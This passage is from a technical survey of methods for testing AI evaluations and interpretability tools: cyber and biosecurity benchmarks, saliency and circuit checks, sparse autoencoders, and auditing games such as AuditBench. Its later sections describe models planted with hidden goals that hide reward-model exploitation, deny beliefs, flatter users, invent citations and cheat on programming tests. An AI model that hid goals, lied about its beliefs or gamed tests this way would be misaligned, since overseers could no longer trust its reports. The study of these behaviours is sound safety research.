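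Evaluators have moved to larger tests such as Zero Energy, a simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers did not deliberately plant a way in, and the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. Because the network was new, the models are unlikely to have relied on a memorised solution.

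If a network has no planted weakness, the institute has no known solution to run on rewritten versions until an attack succeeds. It could then rename the machines, add some idle servers, and replay the attack to confirm that the route still works. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes according to Thesis9, but all of them attacked the same network, so they are only weak evidence about other networks. Testing the model on rewritten versions would show whether its success depended on incidental details. Finding out whether that success extends to other weaknesses would require a network with a different design.

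### Biological and chemical knowledge

Reordering the answers is one simple way to rewrite a multiple-choice question. *WMDP* uses multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) acknowledges that knowledge may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker would also need materials and equipment.

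In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) asked one commercial model each question with the answers in four different orders. As a control, they also asked each question four times with the answers in the same order.

| Questions | Answer changed across four orders | Answer changed across four identical calls | Spread in accuracy across orders |
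|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (1,987) | 37.4% | 9.2% | 0.8 points |
| Biology (1,273) | 10.6% | 2.4% | 1.3 points |

The relation holds for the total score because gains and losses nearly cancel, but it fails on many individual questions. Averaging the model's probabilities over the four orders raised its cybersecurity accuracy from 63.3% to 67.1%, so any single order slightly understated its ability. Averaging four identical calls did not clearly improve accuracy. The rates may be quite different for a chatbot, since this model returns probabilities in one step instead of writing an answer.

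A tester can also remove something essential from a task, in which case the score should fall to chance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes this test on the biology questions. Three models saw the four possible answers without the question and still scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas independent guessing would produce about 20 such cases.

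On those 405 questions, a small model trained for the study scored 73% under normal conditions, compared with 43% on the other 868. Its overall score of 53% therefore probably overstated its knowledge. But some of the 405 may still test knowledge, because if only one of the four answers is a true statement, a model with the relevant biology knowledge can pick it without seeing the question. The researchers also made a version of 1,076 questions that hides the alternatives and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusted for length.

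Developers still use the full set. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four open models scored 78.1% to 86.4% on all 1,273 biology questions and 64.6% to 76.5% on the chemistry questions. Those totals don't show how often the wording of the answer choices was enough to get a question right.

Removing essential information can expose the same problem in specialised biology models. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026) reports a test of BioReason, which takes DNA sequences and a written question. The researchers shuffled the DNA, keeping its length and composition but destroying its order. One version of the model answered 1,227 of 1,449 disease questions correctly with the real DNA and 1,228 with the shuffled DNA. Shuffling changed its answer on about 7% of the questions, while repeating identical prompts changed none, so the DNA had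 some effect. But it did not make the model more accurate, and most of the score must have come from elsewhere, presumably the written part of the prompt.

*BioAgent Bench* (2026) combines both kinds of relation to test agents that analyse biological data. It adds decoy files, which an agent should ignore, and corrupts needed files, a change the agent should notice and report.

Rewriting a chemistry task can change its difficulty even when the molecule stays the same. The common SMILES notation can describe one molecule in several ways. Ethanol, for example, can be CCO or OCC. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini had to find the shortest path between two marked atoms. Its performance fell by about 40% when the strings listed the atoms in a random order, but it named molecules about as well as before. The standard strings always began at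 one of the marked atoms, so the position of the other often revealed the distance. Random order made the task harder by removing this shortcut, so surface cues and added difficulty both contributed to the drop.

Results on other chemistry tasks vary. Rewritten strings consistently lowered accuracy in *MolecularIQ* (2026), while in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) randomizing the atom order changed three small models' accuracy by at most 3 points. In the latter study, switching to a different notation, InChI, raised one model's accuracy by 6 points. InChI includes the molecular formula, and some of the questions were about the formula. The gain disappeared without those questions, so the rewriting had made part of the test easier.

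## Testing interpretability tools

An interpretability tool takes a model as input, usually along with an image or text for the model to process. This gives testers options they don't have with reward models and graders. They can erase what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes, or build a model whose workings they already know and see whether the tool finds them.

A saliency map gives every pixel of an image a number for how much it affected the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes as pixel i changes. Circuit discovery looks for the components of a network that carry out a particular task. These are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. A sparse autoencoder breaks the network's activity at one point, x, into features:

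x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each feature has a direction dⱼ and an activity zⱼ, which is usually zero. The autoencoder's encoder computes the activities, and its decoder stores the directions.

### Randomising the model

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares the maps at each stage. The other trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels. The copy memorises its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

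An edge detector, which outlines objects in an image without using a neural network, fails both tests, yet its output looks very like some popular saliency maps. Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which marks larger regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. It failed, and its maps stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

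For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. One method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and its maps still showed a bird after the researchers had randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to about zero when they kept them.

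A two-pixel model shows why the bird stays visible in the map. If f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). When the second pixel is black, x₂ is 0, so its entry in the map is 0 for any value of w₂. The dark background therefore stays blank whatever the model's weights are.

#### Sound tools that fail

A correct map can also stay the same because of the task. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, a trained network should respond to the digit, but a random one probably will too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, each picture could contain a digit and an added shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave a different map for a random network, so it passed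 on these tasks. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that the original failure doesn't prove that the method ignores the model.

Randomising only the upper layers causes another problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x)),

where φ is the lower layers and g is the randomised upper ones. If φ ignores a patch of grass, f must ignore it too, whatever g does. A faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the randomisation, and the test counts this similarity against it. In networks with skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged, randomising a layer can even leave the outputs much as they were.

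#### Useless tools that pass

The usual measure of how alike two maps look, the structural similarity index, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero. With variances of 0.05 and C = 0.0009, the factor is about 0.009, which is an excellent result in a test that rewards change. A tool that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore pass. Binder and colleagues argue that this also favours gradient maps, which are naturally noisy.

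They also compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map rated most important and measuring the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation, which does badly when testers randomise the model, clearly beat the gradient methods on this test. This doesn't settle which ranking is right, because blurred images are also unlike anything the network saw in training.

The result of a randomisation test can still depend on how similarity is measured. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomisation had a similarity of about 1.00 by rank correlation and 0.99 by an edge-based measure, but only 0.45 to 0.56 by structural similarity. Depending on the measure, a tester could report that the method clearly failed the test or that its maps changed substantially.

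Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, to remove noise before comparing. It only slightly narrowed the largest gap between methods, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second randomises the whole network at once and asks how much more disordered the map becomes:

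score = (H_random − H_trained) ÷ H_trained,

where H is the entropy of the values in the map. Random dots are as disordered before as after, so they score about 0 and no longer look like a good explanation.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the forecasts of weather models, compares the trained model's maps with those of randomised models and, as a control, compares the randomised models' maps with one another across five seeds. If the tool were only detecting edges, both similarities would be 1, and if it were producing random dots, both would be about 0. In this study, the trained model's maps always resembled the randomised models' maps less than those resembled each other, which would not happen with either of these useless tools.

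Randomisation tests therefore work best for rejecting a tool whose output stays the same when the whole model is randomised, on a task where the right explanation should change. They are a poor way to rank the tools that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to attribution methods, likewise treats passing as necessary but not sufficient.

### Models with known workings

Testers can check whether an explanation is right only if they already understand the model it describes. A model with a planted flaw only partly meets this need, because its makers know one flaw in its behaviour but not how the network produces it.

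Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that were x at each position in a text. For "xaxx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. In the resulting network, one component marks each x and an attention head averages the marks, so a circuit-discovery tool should return only those two components.

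Tracr's networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each feature is stored separately, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. A tool could do well on Tracr's networks by exploiting the zero weights.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) offers more realistic models, made by training new networks to follow known circuits. Of its 86 models, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one is based on a circuit that earlier researchers described in GPT-2.

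#### Training a network to follow a circuit

The training swaps activity between two runs. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2 in two steps, first a = 3x and then a + 2. When the input is 1, a is 3 and the output is 5. When the input is 4, a is 12. Replacing a in the first run with its value from the second changes the circuit's output to 12 + 2 = 14.

The researchers choose one component of the new network to compute a. They run the network on input 1, replace that component's activity with its activity on input 4, and penalise any output other than 14. After many such swaps, the component has to carry the value of a and the rest of the network has to use it.

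With this method, an unassigned component may still affect the output, so the answer key could omit part of the network's real circuit even when the network gives the right outputs. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies when swapping an unassigned component changes the output. In the example, the output must stay at 5 after such a swap. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the required result every time on separate validation data.

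#### How the discovery methods did

A circuit-discovery method classifies each component as inside or outside the circuit, so it has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f. If a circuit contains 3 of 12 attention heads and a method returns 5, including all 3, then d is 100% and f is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%.

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 models. The best were ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, and a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. Plain edge attribution patching, which saves time by estimating the effect of each removal from a single gradient, did poorly. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004 for the version that selects whole components). That comparison was much less clear in earlier work, which used circuits that people had worked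 out by hand.

The new models are closer to ordinary networks than Tracr's are. Their weights have a more natural distribution, and when the researchers disabled the components that ACDC rejected, the changes in accuracy correlated better with those in normally trained networks.

These models are still small, and each performs only one task. The training also forces each step of the circuit into a chosen place, while an ordinary network may spread a step over many components or duplicate it. So a method that fails on these models probably isn't ready for a large language model, but a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a large one.

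### Known features for sparse autoencoders

For a sparse autoencoder, the equivalent of a known circuit is a list of known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and generated artificial activity by adding about 20 of them at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on this activity, gave each the correct number of features, and compared every true feature with the closest direction the autoencoder had learned.

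They also measured explained variance, which is 1 when the autoencoder reconstructs the activity perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the average. Developers often treat a high value as a sign that an autoencoder has found real features.

In the easier experiment, all 3,200 features were equally common. Three types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of them. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, and the researchers think this stricter rule left fewer other ways to reconstruct the activity.

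In the harder experiment, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as happens in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

The small share of recovered features and the good reconstruction are easier to reconcile after a calculation. The experiment spread the features evenly on a logarithmic scale, with activation probabilities from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2. If an autoencoder found exactly the commonest 8%, those features would account for

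1 − 10^(−0.08 × 4.3) ≈ 55%

of all activations, where 4.3 is the number of powers of ten in the range. The commonest 43% would account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most features and still describe most of the activity. For safety this is a serious weakness, since a feature linked to a rare but dangerous behaviour may be one of those it misses.

The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real models. Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran the same autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, another 2026 benchmark, whose artificial features are correlated. With 20 features active at a time, TopK was again the best of the four. It explained 90% of the variance, and its average match to the true features was 0.64. BatchTopK explained 80%, with an average match of 0.32.

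### Comparing a tool with a crippled copy

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with copies that had part of their training disabled. In mutation testing terms, the copies are mutants, and the usual quality scores are the tests that should detect them.

They built three kinds of copy:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to activate each one.
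- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move only a limited way, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The patterns that activate each feature are random, while the activation thresholds and the directions are learned in the normal way.

The autoencoders had 73,728 features each and were trained on the activity of layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The table shows the results for BatchTopK with about 160 features active at a time.

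| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a property such as the topic of a news story, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing changes features to alter one fact, such as which country the model places Paris in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same.

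A fourth score measures interpretability. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second copy gets the description and 100 other texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.87.

#### How close the copies came

In the paper's main comparisons, the copies scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoder's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These scores come from different copies, and no single copy matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder did best on probing but much worse than the trained autoencoder on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

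Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on another layer and on Llama 3 8B, using three seeds for each version. Full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons could have missed a real difference. So the scores detect some of the damage, but often by a small margin.

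The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training is free to choose u, so d can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. Among 73,728 directions that are completely random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest would typically reach only about 0.1. The researchers calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, which is true, but a partial match may be enough for a good score.

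With a tighter limit, a minimum cosine of 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68. That limit still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a real feature. With the directions completely frozen, the score was about 0.56, so a little learning seems to raise the score considerably on this test.

The interpretability result has a similar explanation. The score is based on when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen copy has a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is a fairer control here. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the score does drop when activation patterns are random, although even 30% is surprisingly high.

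#### The tool or the scores

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general. This is right for the frozen copies, because a score that barely drops when half of the tool is random can't show that training the other half found anything real. One copy on Llama had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. On that model, the editing score barely differs between a working autoencoder and a useless one.

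The experiments with artificial features count against the tool because the true features were known, the task was solvable, and three popular types of autoencoder failed it.

The paper also tests whether features are meaningful in groups even when single ones are not, by letting the probe use five features instead of one. The best frozen copy was then between 3.0% and 7.9% behind the trained autoencoder, so groups did not separate the two much better than single features did. Even if features were meaningful in groups, that wouldn't justify labelling and editing them one at a time, as researchers usually do.

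In a 2025 paper, Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They found that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three copies on the same data, giving them the same tests, using several seeds, and reporting the gap on each test separately. This takes little extra work for anyone already training an autoencoder.

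### Metamorphic relations for explanations

Testers can also change the model's input instead of the model. If a feature in a sparse autoencoder represents a meaning, it should stay active when someone paraphrases the text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this invariance relation on TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. In the largest autoencoder, common features stayed active in about 96% of cases and rare ones in about 59%.

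The main cause was k, the number of features allowed to be active at once. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the figure for rare features from 65% to 50% on average. At higher k, many features are only just strong enough to be included, and a small change in wording turns them off. Some of these failures may be false alarms, since a rare feature could stand for a particular word and should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word.

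#### Ratings and predictions

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, a paper from June, wrote relations for tools that rate how important each input is to a prediction. If a tool rates income as more important than the age of a house, then changing income should move the predicted price more. With a as the ratings and δ as a fixed change to one input at a time, the relation is

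|aⱼ| > |aₖ| ⇒ |f(x + δ in input j) − f(x)| > |f(x + δ in input k) − f(x)|.

The researchers tested two popular tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions near the case being explained.

The study trained 85 models of six types on each of two datasets, one on Californian house prices, with 8 inputs, and one on red wine quality, with 11. It kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Having many such models makes it possible to test whether different explanations reflect real differences between models.

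| What should happen | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-rated input moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-rated one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top input move in the same direction when it changes | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top inputs are each more sensitive to their own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
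| Changing an input rated unimportant has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two inputs are in proportion to their ratings | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

(The figures are violation rates, over 50 test cases for each dataset.)

The ratings usually put the most and least important inputs in the right order, particularly for housing. The sizes of the ratings are much less reliable, so an input rated twice as high as another often doesn't have twice the effect.

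The third relation has the most worrying result. It requires two things to be true at once, and if each were true half the time by chance, 75% of pairs would violate it. The observed rates are close to that, so when SHAP gave two models different explanations, the difference usually gave no information about how the models responded to changes. SHAP's explanations differed in only 10–12% of comparisons, because the models mostly had the same top input. LIME named the same top input for virtually every wine model, which could mean that this input dominates or that LIME hides differences between models.

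#### When the relation is wrong

Some violations may not be the tool's fault. Take a model that predicts

price = 3 × income + 1 × age,

with both inputs scaled so that their average is 0. For a house with an income of 0.1 and an age of 2, SHAP's ratings are 0.3 and 2, because age accounts for most of the difference from the average price. But adding 1 to income raises the price by 3, and adding 1 to age raises it by only 1. The relation fails even though SHAP has done exactly what it promises. LIME estimates the slopes themselves, so the relation suits it better, and this may explain part of its advantage on the housing data. Spieker and colleagues themselves say that a violation calls for further analysis and doesn't necessarily mean that the tool has failed.

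The changed inputs can also be unrealistic. The housing data include each district's longitude and latitude, and changing only the longitude can move a coastal district into the Pacific. Adding bedrooms without adding rooms can give a home more bedrooms than rooms. The training data contain no such homes, so training did not determine what the model should predict for them. A large change in the prediction may therefore not reflect how the model treats real homes.

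A smaller δ keeps the inputs more realistic but can make an important input appear to have no effect. All the models that the researchers kept are built from decision trees, whose predictions change only when an input crosses a threshold, and a small change may not cross one. Replacing a value with one from a similar real case would be safer than adding a fixed amount, though the resulting combination of values should still be plausible.

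#### Changing a model's internal activity

Researchers often pick a feature inside a language model because it is active whenever some behaviour occurs, then turn it off and expect the behaviour to change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether it does in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Turning off the feature with the strongest association barely changed this probability, but turning off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

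One study compared two ways of predicting the effect of turning off a single feature. A prediction based on the association between the feature and the output got the direction right in 17–35% of cases across four models. A prediction based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the feature's activity, got it right in 91–97%. The low figure is partly because the association was measured only at the last word of the prompt, so it predicts no effect for a feature active only earlier. Even so, a tester who wants to know what a feature does should measure the effect of changing it.

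Such edits can take the model outside its normal range. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the range of activity they had observed. However, they compared each edit with at most eleven prompts, whose differences can cover only ten of the model's thousands of directions, so almost any edit would have gone outside them. A larger sample of ordinary text would better show which edits are unnatural.

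The strength of an edit also affects test results. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an edit meant to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". The first version succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs. When the researchers scaled the second to the same overall size, it failed on 11 of those 175. When they scaled it to have the same overall effect on the model's output, it agreed with the first version on all 304. The second scaling method uses the outputs under test, which makes agreement more likely. Anyone who claims that two features have different effects therefore needs to report how they matched the strength of the edits.

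## Testing methods that look for hidden behaviour and hidden ability

An auditing method looks for something that a model's ordinary answers don't reveal, such as a secret loyalty or an ability it holds back during tests. It usually combines one or more tools with an investigator, either a person or an AI agent, who decides what to try and interprets the results. To test such a method, researchers give a planted model, the mutant, to an investigator who doesn't know its flaw. The investigator kills the mutant by identifying the flaw.

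In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, the forerunner of these tests. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that aim. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. Such a game has only one mutant, and the teams can't play it again once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which start each investigation with no memory of the last one.

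### Checking the planted model

Like any other mutant, a model with a planted flaw needs a witness to show that the flaw is there. If the training failed to install the flaw, an investigator who finds nothing is right, but the tester will record a miss. The makers must also show that the training broke nothing else. An investigator might flag a damaged model merely because it repeats itself or has forgotten basic facts. Damage can also hide the flaw from a tool that would find it in an undamaged model.

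Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, set out three checks for a model with a planted flaw: the flaw is present, the model keeps its general abilities, and its writing and internal activity look natural. To check that the flaw is present, they measure how often the model shows the behaviour with and without the trigger. One of their models is trained to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. If such a model chose that diagnosis for 80% of women and 75% of otherwise identical men, it would mostly have learned to diagnose arthritis in either sex, and an investigator who reported no bias against women would be nearly right.

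They also listed what 11 earlier projects had measured. All 11 reported how often the planted behaviour appeared. Only four clearly reported the model's general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of its ordinary conversation.

These omissions can affect a tool's results. Wang and colleagues retested 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car. The models' conversation scores had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had changed noticeably. Retraining them by a gentler method repaired much of the damage. One of the nine tools tested on both versions, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activity into words. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, it also did better on those that had kept more of their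 general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The training methods differed in other ways too, so the damage may not be the whole cause. Still, a tester who used only damaged models could underrate the tool.

One remedy is to move the planted model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted.

At q = 1 the model has the full flaw and all the damage, and at q = 0 it is the original. The makers look for a value in between that keeps the flaw and removes most of the damage.

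#### Planted lies

Testing a lie detector requires evidence that the model is lying, and a false statement alone isn't enough. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. If it has come to believe the claim, or has learned the sentence as a reflex, the detector is correct not to flag it, and the model is an equivalent mutant. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

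The researchers then trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One assumes the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chooses the feminine form, but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no. The control cases are similar questions that the model should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age.

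Three detectors use the model's internal activity or the probabilities of its words. When the researchers prompted the original models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers correctly cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 planted models. A language model given the written reasoning reached 0.82, but this score is partly circular because the researchers had included only models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

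### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench in February 2026 to make auditing games repeatable. It has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in it. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also gave every model either weaker or stronger training not to confess, which made 56 models in total (14 behaviours × 2 planting methods × 2 strengths of training).

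To check that the behaviours were present, the researchers ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring its behaviour out. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama did.

The search for side effects revealed a serious fault. A language model read 11,060 transcripts of investigations, looking for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In about 20% of them, the model under investigation finished its answer and then wrote an imaginary reply from the user. Nearly all these transcripts came from models with the stronger training against confessing. In that training data, an average of 11.2% of the examples wrongly ended with a user's message instead of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and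 the remaining flags were false alarms.

This second, accidental flaw could have distorted the benchmark, because one of the auditing tools works by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. In further checks, three of the retrained models kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts.

#### Success rates

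The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the planted model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model decided whether any of them was right. The experiment ran each of 13 configurations 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

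| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts written in bulk | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts written in bulk | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with prompts written in bulk | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
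| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model a fragment of raw text to continue instead of a chat message. In the more successful version, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied fragments at once, and the agent gets all the results together. Honesty steering changes the model's internal activity in the direction that separates honest answers from dishonest ones. Steering did more harm than good because the altered models often falsely reported being misaligned, and the agent followed these false leads.

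All 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the success rates in the table don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Some successes may also be lucky guesses. A tester could estimate how many by comparing the agent's guesses about one model with the behaviours planted in the others. Small differences between tools also mean little, because the 896 runs for each tool cover only 14 behaviours.

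*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool that scored slightly higher. It is a small add-on, trained across hundreds of models with planted flaws, that makes each model describe its own flaw when asked. The add-on raised the agent's success rate to 59% on AuditBench's models, which were not used to train it. The paper reports 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for text completion. The two teams may have used different versions of the models, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

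### Evidence that the agent fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the tools' outputs without the agent. For each tool, a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on this test helped the agent little or not at all. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could run the text completion tool itself, it never did. The agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the bulk version reliably exposed.

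A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted flaw, such as self-preservation.

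In other cases the agent had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One planted model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence, so a tool can pass the first test and fail the second.

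The same kind of tool worked well elsewhere. Using chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation led it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better still, with 14 or 15 successes. A success rate on AuditBench therefore depends on both the tool and the agent. A stronger agent might use the same evidence better, which could change the ranking of tools as well as their scores.

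### How the planting method changes the result

The 58.0% for text completion is an average of very different results. On models trained on documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confessing and 82.6% with the stronger, so the models trained on conversations must have averaged only about 31%. In text completion, a model continues a document, which closely resembles how the models trained on documents learned their behaviour.

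The tools' average success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The five tools that use a model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by about 4 points on the hardest. Whether these tools look helpful or harmful therefore depends on which mutants the tester uses.

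#### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on examples that all share one theme, or narrow fine-tuning, can leave traces that make the theme easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after such training on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the theme. At each of the first few words they calculated

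average difference = average of (activity after training − activity before training).

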